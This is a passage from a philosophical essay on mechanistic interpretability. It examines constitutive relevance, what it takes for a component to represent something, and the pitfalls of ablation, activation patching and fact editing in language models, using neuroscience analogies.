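Baumgartner and Casini prefer No De-Coupling, a theory they proposed in 2017. Craver's original test failed because nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts. No De-Coupling starts from this problem and holds that constitution consists in this unbreakable link. A part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it belongs to at least one set of parts that meets four conditions.

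- Parthood: what the parts do takes place within the region of space and time that the phenomenon occupies.
- Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon that researchers have considered also changes at least one part in the set.
- Minimality: the set has no spare members, so the coupling would fail without any one of them.
- No De-Coupling: the coupling survives however many further causes researchers consider.

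To apply this to the mimosa, researchers would look for a way to make the leaves fold without changing any part in the set. If enough attempts failed, they could infer, but not prove, that the set constitutes the folding. Unlike matched interlevel experiments, the theory gives a criterion for excluding parts. Baumgartner and Casini say it counts both kidneys, because each belongs to some minimal set, and excludes the bicycle's bracket, because the bracket and the bicycle's movement have no common causes. *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* (2020) argues that the theory describes research on memory better than mutual manipulability does. Piccinini rejects the theory, as he does the objection to Craver, because a single push moves both the cart and the groceries, so there are no separate paths to them.

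The theory is hard to apply to a transformer. Suppose the phenomenon is the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The model computes these from the last vector in the residual stream. As long as the weights stay fixed, nothing upstream can change the scores without changing that vector, and an experimenter can change the vector without changing anything earlier. So the entries of the last vector that affect the scores seem to form a minimal set, which excludes everything the earlier layers did to produce them. If the phenomenon is instead the whole computation in full detail, the set includes every activation. To get a useful answer, researchers would have to describe the capacity at some intermediate level of detail, and the theory has no rule for choosing that level.

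### Studying networks like organisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, because training gives these systems an internal organisation that nobody designed. In this approach, researchers break a capacity into simpler ones (decomposition), assign these to parts of the system (localization), and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

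Their main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They found neurons that respond to curves, traced the neurons' connections back to the input, and described a circuit of about 50,000 parameters in which simple line detectors combine into curve detectors. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves with different fills and colours, to check that the neurons weren't just responding to particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the description, and the new network responded to images much as the original did.

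Rebuilding the circuit is a demanding check, because a description that omits something important will probably produce a network that doesn't work. Craver's conditions don't include this check. But here it explains only curve detection, a small part of classifying images. Kästner and Crook want to know how AI systems work as a whole, and their briefer example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is closer to that aim. When someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which helps explain this error of the whole model.

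Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), considers the objection that neural networks aren't genuine mechanisms. Mechanisms have physical parts, but computers usually simulate a network by multiplying matrices, without giving each neuron its own hardware. Rabiza replies that a description of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which omits physical details but describes organised parts and what they do. Such a sketch seems good enough for matched interlevel experiments, which don't require a part to have a location, but it is less clear that it is enough for No De-Coupling, which does require one. Rabiza also warns that breaking a network down function by function doesn't guarantee that we will know the algorithm the whole network follows.

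Millière and Buckner compare interventions on language models with drugs, brain stimulation and gene knockouts. They are cautious about ablation because networks often spread information over many neurons. Removing one neuron then disrupts the way many others work together, which makes it hard to tell what the removed neuron did. They also say that an intervention's effect shouldn't be explainable as a mere disturbance that pushes the network outside the conditions of its training. This requirement is close to Craver and colleagues' matching condition.

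### The four conditions in a language model

The conditions translate fairly directly into the methods that interpretability researchers already use.

| Condition | In the worm | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Tap the head while silencing ALML | Ablate the feature on prompts that normally elicit the behaviour |
| Stimulation | Pass a current into ALML | Steer with the feature on prompts that normally don't elicit the behaviour |
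| Top-down detection | Tap the head and record from ALML | Record the feature's activation while the model produces the behaviour |
| Matching | Compare the firing under stimulation with the firing after a tap | Compare the activation under steering with the recorded range |

Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge study meets only some of these conditions. It included recording and steering the feature but not ablating it, and the steering used ten times the highest recorded value, which does not meet the matching condition.

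Tigges and colleagues' work on sentiment comes much closer, since it includes recording, ablation, patching and steering. Patching makes matching easier to satisfy because each value it inserts comes from a real run of the model, though even natural values can mislead in an unnatural combination. However, Tigges and colleagues ran their ablation and patching experiments on Pythia models of different sizes, so combining the results assumes that these different networks work in the same way.

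### An invented example of failed matching

Suppose a model replies in French to 97 percent of French questions and 1 percent of English ones (all numbers here are invented). Researchers find a direction *d* in the residual stream along which the activation, *x·d*, is between 4 and 9 on French questions and between 0 and 1 on English ones. When they delete the direction, the model replies in French to only 45 percent of French questions. So far, inhibition and top-down detection both succeed.

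The researchers then steer on English questions by adding *αd* to the activations. With *α* = 6, in the middle of the French range, the model replies in French 2 percent of the time. This rises to 3 percent with *α* = 8 and 90 percent with *α* = 40. But 40 is more than four times the highest value that any French question produces, so the last result fails the matching condition. For the same reason, we learn little from killing ALML about what happens when a hair brushes the worm.

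One explanation could be that the steering affects another direction, *g*. Suppose *g* carries requests to translate something into French, and the model replies in French whenever *x·g* exceeds 5. Ordinary French questions leave *x·g* near zero. But *d* and *g* overlap slightly, with *d·g* = 0.2, so steering along *d* also changes the value along *g*:

(*x* + *αd*)·*g* = *x·g* + *α*(*d·g*)

With *α* = 6, the value along *g* rises by only 1.2, which makes no difference. With *α* = 40, it rises by 8, and the model responds as if someone had asked for a translation. The steering produces French, but through a route the model doesn't use for ordinary French questions.

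This doesn't make *d* irrelevant. The ablation and the recordings are still evidence for it, and *d* may work only in combination with other features that are active on French text. If steering at 6 had produced French replies 80 percent of the time, we would have had good reason to think *d* met all four conditions.

### When nearly every unit lies on a path

Passing this test may do little to distinguish one part from another. Because attention heads and neurons all add to the residual stream, nearly every unit in a transformer lies on some path from the prompt to the reply. The few exceptions include the last layer's computation at earlier positions, which can't affect the next token. If being on a path is enough for causal betweenness, nearly every unit is constitutively relevant to nearly everything the model does.

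Baumgartner and Casini distinguish being on a causal path from taking part in a process that actually carries an effect. In their example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain level makes hair grow. If finasteride can't lower testosterone that far, a causal path runs from the drug to hair growth, but the drug has no effect on it. On this stricter reading, an input must give a component values that make a difference to the output.

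Which components qualify then depends on the comparison. Suppose researchers ask a model the same question in French and in English and want to know why it replies in different languages. A component that does the same thing in both cases can't explain the difference, even if ablating it would ruin both replies. Such a component resembles the bicycle's bracket, and so do the model's weights, which don't change with the prompt. Craver and colleagues would want to include these stable parts. But Baumgartner and Casini argue that if the bracket counts, it is hard to exclude gravity. For a language model, it would likewise be hard to exclude the power supply. Craver's original account could exclude the power supply because it required components to be parts of the whole, but the 2021 version dropped that requirement.

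Many components will still differ slightly between the French and English questions, and these differences will slightly affect the scores, so betweenness is best treated as a matter of degree. Researchers can measure it with activation patching, in which they patch one component's activity from the French question into the network's run on the English question and see how much more likely a French reply becomes. If one head accounts for a third of the difference and another for a ten-thousandth, an explanation should start with the larger effect, but researchers still have to choose where to stop. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), some researchers define mechanistic interpretability as finding a complete causal pathway from inputs to outputs. In a network this densely connected, a literally complete pathway would include almost every component.

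The comparison also has to specify an input and an output. "Replying in French to French questions" does this, but "understanding French" doesn't until someone says which inputs and outputs would show understanding. Even a part with a large effect on the right output may not represent anything. For example, a bicycle's spindle causally links pedalling to movement but represents neither.

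## What must a component do to count as representing something?

A computer's power supply is part of the mechanism behind everything the computer does. Unplugging it during a chess game stops the program. But the power supply represents nothing about the game, since it delivers the same voltage whoever is winning. The cooling fan is a slightly harder case because it may run faster while the program analyses a complicated position, so an engineer could learn something about the position from the fan's speed. But the program doesn't use the fan's speed to choose a move.

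The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria that rule out both parts. Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept versions of them, and her contribution is to turn each into something researchers can test on a language model. She chooses a component and splits the rest of the network into what comes before it (upstream) and what comes after it (downstream). For each input *s*, the component has an activation vector *h(s)*. The vehicle is the whole pattern of these vectors across the inputs of some task. It represents a property *Z* if it meets these conditions:

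- Information: the pattern carries information about *Z*.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activation on a particular input can, at least in principle, get *Z* wrong.

Harding calls these building blocks for a theory of representation, and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Her tests are easiest to follow with a simple property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. English verbs usually agree with their subjects in number, so researchers can check the model's verb to see whether it got the number right.

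### Why decoding is not enough

Harding's test for information is whether someone can train a successful probe, meaning one that predicts *Z* well on inputs it wasn't trained on. The probe's average error, or loss *L*, puts a lower limit on how much the activations reveal about *Z*:

*I(Z;h)* = *H(Z)* − *H(Z|h)* ≥ *H(Z)* − *L*

*H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the subject's number before anyone looks at the activations, and *H(Z|h)* is what remains afterwards. If half the subjects are plural, *H(Z)* is one bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

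This test is easy to pass because a network's activations preserve nearly everything about its input, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the subject's number itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the network corresponds to these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Popular probes with a hidden layer did well on the random labels too, so their success on real grammar is much weaker evidence that the network represents it.

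A probe that passes this check may still have found something the network never uses. Neuroscientists have the same problem. In *Finding Decodable Information That Can Be Read Out in Behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) trained classifiers on brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The classifiers could read an object's category from activity throughout the visual system. The researchers then tested whether the same classifiers predicted how quickly people sorted the objects. If the brain relies on a category boundary similar to the classifier's, people should be quicker to sort objects whose activity lies far from it. This held in only some of the regions, and the link was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. Even there the evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the activity to see whether the sorting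 changed.

### Removing the information

Researchers can change a network's activity, and Harding's test for use requires it. The intervention, *a*, must make the activation less informative about *Z* to the downstream part of the network. Nobody knows exactly how that part reads the activation, so she uses probes as stand-ins for it. An intervention meets her ablate condition if every successful and plausible probe *g* for *Z* becomes less certain:

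*H(g(a(h(s))))* > *H(g(h(s)))*

The intervention must also preserve other information. Her control condition is that the probes for every other property give almost the same predictions as before. If an intervention meets both conditions and makes the output for a given input worse "in an expected way", the system uses the targeted information on that input.

Her example is the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", where the model should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose a probe gives a 95 percent chance that the subject is singular, which is an entropy of 0.29 bits. After the intervention, the probe gives even odds, or one bit. If the model has lost the subject's number, it should now give "waves" and "wave" about equal probability. A switch from "waves" to "waved" would be a change of tense and no evidence about number. The control condition matters because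 the intervention might also have scrambled the record of which noun is the subject, which would bring the probabilities of the two verbs closer for a different reason.

Nobody can check every possible probe or every other property, so Harding treats her conditions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. She suggests training several probes as a sample of the possible ones.

The best-known approximation is amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. They train a linear probe to find a property, delete the direction it uses, and repeat with new probes until no linear probe can find the property. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. They tested the method on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. How well a probe could find a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions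 depended on it. Some properties were easy to decode, but erasing them made little difference.

Harding has two reservations about the method. A nonlinear probe can sometimes still find the property after erasure, so the network may still use it even if erasing it has no effect. The deleted directions may also overlap with those for other properties, so a large effect doesn't prove that the erased property was responsible.

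### Reversing the subject's number in BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used the same search for directions, but reversed the information as well as erasing it. They gave BERT sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire [blank] happy" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". Their probes supplied a set of directions *b*₁ to *b*ₖ that separate singular from plural subjects. If λ₁ to λₖ are the activation's values along these directions, the intervention is:

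*h*′ = *h* − α(λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₖ*b*ₖ)

Setting α = 1 deletes the information, and setting α = 2 produces a mirror image, which should represent the opposite number. The main results use eight directions and α = 5.

Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb 91.7 percent of the time. When Hao and Linzen applied the intervention at every word in layer 8 of 12, BERT chose the wrong verb 84.6 percent of the time. This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary loss of accuracy. Damage that made BERT's choices random would push its accuracy towards 50 percent, but BERT reliably picked the verb form for a subject of the opposite number.

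Hao and Linzen also partly checked the control condition. They applied the intervention to words that have no number, meaning everything except nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Changing eight random directions instead raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by a factor of about 53. The check doesn't rule out changes to other information about the subject, such as whether it is a person. The high value of α is another weakness because it turns each λ into −4λ, which is four times as far from zero, with the opposite sign. But lower values produced the same pattern with smaller effects.

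The finding extends beyond BERT. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single direction for grammatical number in each of six language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Removing it made subject-verb agreement worse, and flipping it reversed which verb form the models ranked higher.

In its last layers, BERT also encodes the subject's number at the subject's position without using it there to choose the verb. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used a probe to read a noun's number almost perfectly in every layer. But when Hao and Linzen altered the activation at the subject in layers 10 to 12, BERT's choice of verb didn't change. By then the information had reached the position of the missing verb, and altering it there in layer 12 cut accuracy to 7.6 percent. The information at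 the subject might still matter for some other task, such as predicting the noun itself, which is why Harding defines use relative to a task.

Conversely, manipulating a feature can give a misleading idea of what it normally does. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a feature in the small model Pythia-70M that strongly promotes plural verbs when someone turns it up. But in sentences that begin like "The dogs that the cat sees", where the next verb should agree with "dogs", the feature in normal operation followed the number of the nearer noun, "cat", and the model didn't use it for agreement with "dogs" at all.

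### Getting the number wrong

The remaining criterion concerns the model's mistakes. If a component represents the subject's number, some of these mistakes should occur because the component encodes the wrong number, and correcting it should fix the verb. Harding requires a "correct" intervention, which must bring the probes' predictions closer to the truth without changing other information. Suppose the subject is singular but a probe gives that only a 5 percent chance. Harding measures the distance from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 4.3 bits here. Raising the probability to 60 percent cuts the distance to 0.7 bits. If the model now prefers the singular verb, the original activation misrepresented the subject's number.

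Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already done something similar with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory. They trained probes to read from the network's state whether the verb's subject was singular or plural. In the upper layer, the probes were right about 90 percent of the time on sentences where the network chose the correct verb, and 62 percent of the time where it chose the wrong one. The probes' errors often began at the subject itself, before any distracting noun appeared, so the researchers adjusted the network's state just after the subject. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), this moved the probe's prediction slightly closer to the truth, and the network then made considerably fewer mistakes.

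Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it, but for a single activation her test gives the same result in both cases. If an activation favours neither singular nor plural, pushing it towards the correct number would also improve the verb, although the activation was uninformative rather than mistaken. The probes can help to separate the two cases. On the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, they did worse than chance after the distracting noun. This suggests that the state had come to favour the wrong number, although Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the information had disappeared.

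### Dogs, horses and plural subjects

To correct an activation, we must know what it is supposed to represent. In "The key to the cabinets", for example, a component might be in the state that normally goes with plurals. That state is wrong if the component represents the number of the subject, but right if it represents the number of the nearest noun, in which case the mistake lies in how the rest of the network uses it. Harding says her criteria don't settle such questions.

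The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in the 1980s why correlation can't settle what a state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains his disjunction problem with a brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes occurs when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. Similarly, a network state that usually occurs with plural subjects might represent "plural subject, or singular subject near a plural noun", in which case it would never be wrong.

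Real features raise a version of this problem even when nothing goes wrong. Solinsky and Pakhomov found several features in Pythia-70M's first layer that mark plural nouns and affect the verb. One is most active on words for people and groups of people, such as "women", "farmers" and "companies", and another on words for objects, such as "balloons" and "lamps".

A probe for plural nouns could succeed with either feature, but it can't determine whether the first one's content is plurals in general or only plural people and groups.

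### What training might supply

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, answers Fodor by appealing to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts, so only pumping is the heart's function. Likewise, if a brain state evolved to guide behaviour towards dogs, it represents dogs, and it misrepresents when a horse sets it off.

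*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training gives parts of a network their functions, much as evolution does for parts of an organism. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever helped to reduce the loss. The analogy isn't exact, because training modifies one network, while natural selection favours some organisms over others. But each adjustment depends on its expected effect on the loss, which seems to be enough to say what function a state has.

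This gives a fairly definite answer for the number direction. A pair of scissors is one object, but English speakers write "the scissors are". A state that tracked the number of objects would lead to the wrong verb, so training on English text should favour a state that tracks grammatical number.

A component's function can't always settle which property it represents. Philosophers' usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, so selection can't settle whether the frog's brain represents flies or small dark moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) traces this objection to Fodor. It applies to networks whenever two properties always occur together in the training text. Harding accepts that if no intervention can separate the two properties either, there may be no fact about which one the component represents.

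Donald Davidson's Swampman raises a different difficulty. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of a person. Classical teleosemantics implies that the duplicate's brain states represent nothing, because it has no evolutionary history. The equivalent for a network would be a second BERT whose weights happened to come from a random number generator. It would choose the same verbs as the original and respond to Hao and Linzen's intervention in the same way, but on this view its states would have no content.

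### Relations that explain success

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), also ties representation to function, but he allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first, but thinks they acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, so the accidental BERT would need further training to acquire content, or perhaps users who kept it because it worked.

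In Shea's account, a state's content depends on an exploitable relation between the state and the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence, the kind of match a map has with its territory. The relation fixes content if it helps to explain how the system succeeds at a task that evolution or learning has stabilised. This favours the subject over the nearest noun in the earlier example. A correlation with the nearest noun would explain why a model gets "The dogs bark" right, but not why it usually gets "The key to the cabinets is" right. The disjunctive content explains no more of the model's success, since the cases it adds are the ones where the model fails.

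*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies the idea to structural correspondence. Each of a rat's place cells is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. On several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal. If so, the match between connection strength and distance explains why the rat reaches the goal, and that match can therefore give the cells their content.

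Language models contain such matches too. Williams discusses a study which found that models trained only on text have more similar activations for the names of more similar colours. The match was modest, and Williams warns that such matches are easy to find. It might be a coincidence, or the activations might match how people use colour words, which in turn matches the colours. If the task is to predict text, the pattern of word use may be enough to explain the model's success, and then the activations would represent facts about words. To show that they represent colours, researchers would have to find a task involving colours themselves and show that the match helps the model succeed at it.

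It's unclear which tasks a chatbot's training has stabilised. Harding points out that developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it with a different objective, and that models pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt. Some philosophers think the tuning gives models tasks that concern the world beyond text. If they are right, then on Shea's account tuning could change what a state represents even if the state hardly changed. No probe or ablation on the finished model would reveal this, because the difference is in the model's history.

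### Is content only a gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks this search for content is partly misguided. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argues that a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes. When scientists add that a state represents an edge or a fly, they are giving a gloss that helps people understand how the computation contributes to something they care about, such as vision. The gloss isn't part of the theory, and scientists choose it partly to suit their purposes. On this view, the arithmetic of Hao and Linzen's intervention fully explains how it changes BERT's output, and "plural" is a helpful label for the directions.

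Harding's approach is compatible with much of this. She lets the researcher choose the task, so what a component represents depends on what the researcher wants to explain. She adds that even if models have no meaning of their own, researchers would still need an account of why representational explanations are useful.

Shea replies that success is a relation between a system and something outside it. The arithmetic explains why BERT produced "are", but not why "are" was correct. To explain why BERT is usually correct, we have to mention how its internal states relate to the subject of the sentence. Egan can answer that the gloss describes this relation. But researchers can't choose any gloss they like. If Hao and Linzen had labelled their directions "tense", they would have predicted that reversing them turns "is" into "was", and an experiment could have proved them wrong.

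Egan's view is more persuasive where no experiment can separate the candidate contents. If two properties always occur together in the training text and in every test, a researcher who picks one as the content is choosing a convenient description. For subject number, the researcher chooses the task but doesn't decide whether BERT then picks the wrong verb.

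## Does changing a component show what it represents?

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but stops doing so when a researcher ablates one of its attention heads. The head therefore affects the answer. Hu and colleagues warn that this doesn't reveal the head's role in the computation, because several roles could produce the same effect. In this example, at least four roles could.

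- The head looks up the name of the capital.
- An earlier component looks up the name, and the head moves it to the end of the sentence.
- The head lowers the scores of rival answers, such as "Lyon".
- The head adds much the same vector whatever the question is, and later layers don't work properly without it.

To choose between these roles, researchers have to check more than whether the answer is still "Paris". If the head suppresses rival answers, ablating it should raise the score of "Lyon" and leave the score of "Paris" unchanged. If it moves the name, a probe should find "Paris" at the word "France" before the head acts. If it adds a constant vector, ablating it should also disrupt answers unrelated to France. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions like these from each proposed role, including predictions about what should stay the same.

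Knowing a component's role doesn't always tell us what it represents. A head that always adds the same vector has a role but no content, because its activity carries no information about the question. A head that looks up names might represent a country's capital or its best-known city. Both interpretations predict the same results for France but different ones for Australia, where the capital, Canberra, is not the best-known city.

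### The Donkey Kong transistors

Neuroscientists rarely know the true role of the part they are studying, so they can't easily check whether their experiments would reveal it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The simulation included all 3,510 transistors of the chip, which was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

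Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while another 200 each stopped two and 186 each stopped only one. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that cells whose damage stopped only Donkey Kong represent that game.

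Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that are not specific to any game. Presumably the start-up code of the other two games never required the damaged transistor to be off when it mattered. A fourth game would probably have produced a different list. Even the claim that Donkey Kong needs these transistors is a little too strong, since a transistor stuck on can do harm by passing a signal it should have blocked.

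A transistor in an adding circuit might switch on whenever there is a digit to carry, whichever game is running. If it represents anything, it represents the carried digit. Recording the transistors' activity didn't reveal this either. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of these transistors was directly related to brightness.

Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor was running. If it had repeated the same sum, damage to the adding circuits would have stood out. Nobody can make a language model do only one operation, because even a question about capitals requires it to process grammar, names and the format of the answer. Researchers can partly isolate an operation by comparing prompts that differ in a single respect.

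### When silencing and destroying disagree

Adult zebra finches sing a courtship song they learned when young. Researchers think that a brain area called HVC generates the song's timing, and another area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory signals. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected the Nif of five birds with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their song had broken down into something like a young bird's babbling. In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif permanently. When these birds started singing again two days later, without any practice, their songs were much the same as before.

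The lesions show that the bird can produce the pattern of the song without Nif, although the drug result alone would suggest that Nif helps produce it. To find out why the drug had such a large effect, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over the following hours, and its pattern during singing was back to normal within about three days. The initial disturbance was greater when they had destroyed more of Nif. They propose that HVC depends on its usual level of excitation and can adjust when that level changes, but not immediately. They also checked that the drug hadn't leaked into HVC. The same dose given slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no effect on the song.

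Similarly, silencing the motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned sequence of two lever presses 700 milliseconds apart, although rats can still perform the sequence after losing that area altogether.

Permanent lesions are not always the better guide. *Methods matter* (2018) describes two areas in the primate brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that loses either one has only temporary difficulties, but an animal that loses both has lasting ones, so destroying just one would hide its contribution. The kind of disturbance matters too. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) reports that stimulating Nif's nerve endings in HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time did not disrupt the song. Silencing one area can also affect others. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (2021) reports that silencing part of a monkey's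 visual cortex changed how neurons outside the target area responded to images. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Reardon (2015) reports the neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth's view that any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

Ablating part of a language model is more like giving the drug than making the lesion. The later layers keep the weights they learned with the component present, so they can't adapt as HVC did. Other components sometimes compensate within the same run, however. A large effect might therefore mean only that later layers were missing their usual input. Researchers can test for this by replacing the component's activity with its average over many prompts instead of with zero. The average supplies the usual level of input but no information about the current prompt. If the behaviour survives averaging but not zeroing,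 it didn't depend on the component's information about the prompt.

### A patch that opens its own route

Activation patching inserts values from a real run, but it can go wrong in another way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number from input to output through three hidden units.

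- Unit 1 holds a copy of the input, but its connection to the output has weight 0. Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected.
- Unit 2 is 0 on every input, but its connection to the output has weight 2. They call it dormant.
- Unit 3 holds a copy of the input, and its connection to the output has weight 1, so it does all the work.

When the input is 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When the input is 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher patches hidden-unit values from the run on 5 into the run on 1 to find where the network represents the number.

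| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row is the surprising one. It involves only units 1 and 2, so we can work it out in two dimensions. The run on 1 is at the point (1, 0) and the run on 5 is at (5, 0). The diagonal is the direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2). Along *v*, the runs have the values 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2. The patch adds this difference in the direction *v*:

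(1, 0) + (4/√2)(1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)

Unit 2 is now at 2, a value it doesn't have on any input, and it adds 4 to the output. The output changes from 1 to 5, just as it would if the diagonal held the network's number. But the difference between the runs came from unit 1, the effect on the output came from unit 2, and the network never uses the two together.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to", which should end with "Anna". To complete them correctly, the model tracks which name came first. The researchers searched for a direction that carries this information using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They searched among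 the neurons of one middle layer, which earlier work had found to matter very little for the task.

The search succeeded anyway, and patching the direction it found closed 47 percent of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the figure fell to 14 percent. Patching all of the layer's neurons together widened the gap slightly. In the residual stream, the same three patches closed 141, 128 and 124 percent of the gap, where anything above 100 means that the wrong name scored higher on average. In perhaps the most telling check, they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, and the search still found a direction, which worked even better than the original.

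### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that these directions reflect the ordinary way networks spread information over many units, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They point out that unit 3, which does carry the number, fails Makelov and colleagues' test. If we keep only the part of unit 3's direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the patch changes the output to 1.8 instead of 5.

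The arithmetic is right, but it depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length one. The diagonal, treated the same way, gives 2.6. If we rescale both to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, both give 5. In neither case can the test identify the diagonal as the misleading direction in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable here. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the difference between the units is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the axes could make the diagonal look like the natural place for the number. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix a layer's neurons with the residual stream, so their objection assumes that the neurons and the residual stream are separate parts.

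Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch on the neurons closed almost half of the gap in scores but changed the model's answer only 4 percent of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that closes half the gap matters even if it can't change the answer alone. In a further experiment on facts, they trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only find a direction that produces the other prompt's answer, and that researchers should test directions on examples they didn't use in training.

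The two sides disagree more about what to call the result than about GPT-2 itself. Both conclude that this layer's neurons play little or no part in tracking the order of the names, and both find a much better direction in the residual stream. The result with random weights is the main reason to be cautious about inferring what a component represents from patching it. A layer of random weights can't have learned to represent the order of the names, but patching it can still make the model behave as if the order had changed.

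### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Like patching, a permanent change to the weights can succeed in the wrong place. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method that changes a fact in a model by editing the weights of one layer, so that the model outputs, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They chose the layer with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restores the original activations at one place at a time. The places where this brings the answer back are supposed to hold the fact.

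Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. They edited each of 652 facts that the model GPT-J reproduced correctly, at several layers. If tracing located the facts and edits worked best there, a stronger tracing result for a fact at a given layer should have meant a more successful edit at that layer. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

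One reason to be careful with these figures is that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They found an exception when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and editing the model to give the correct answer. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

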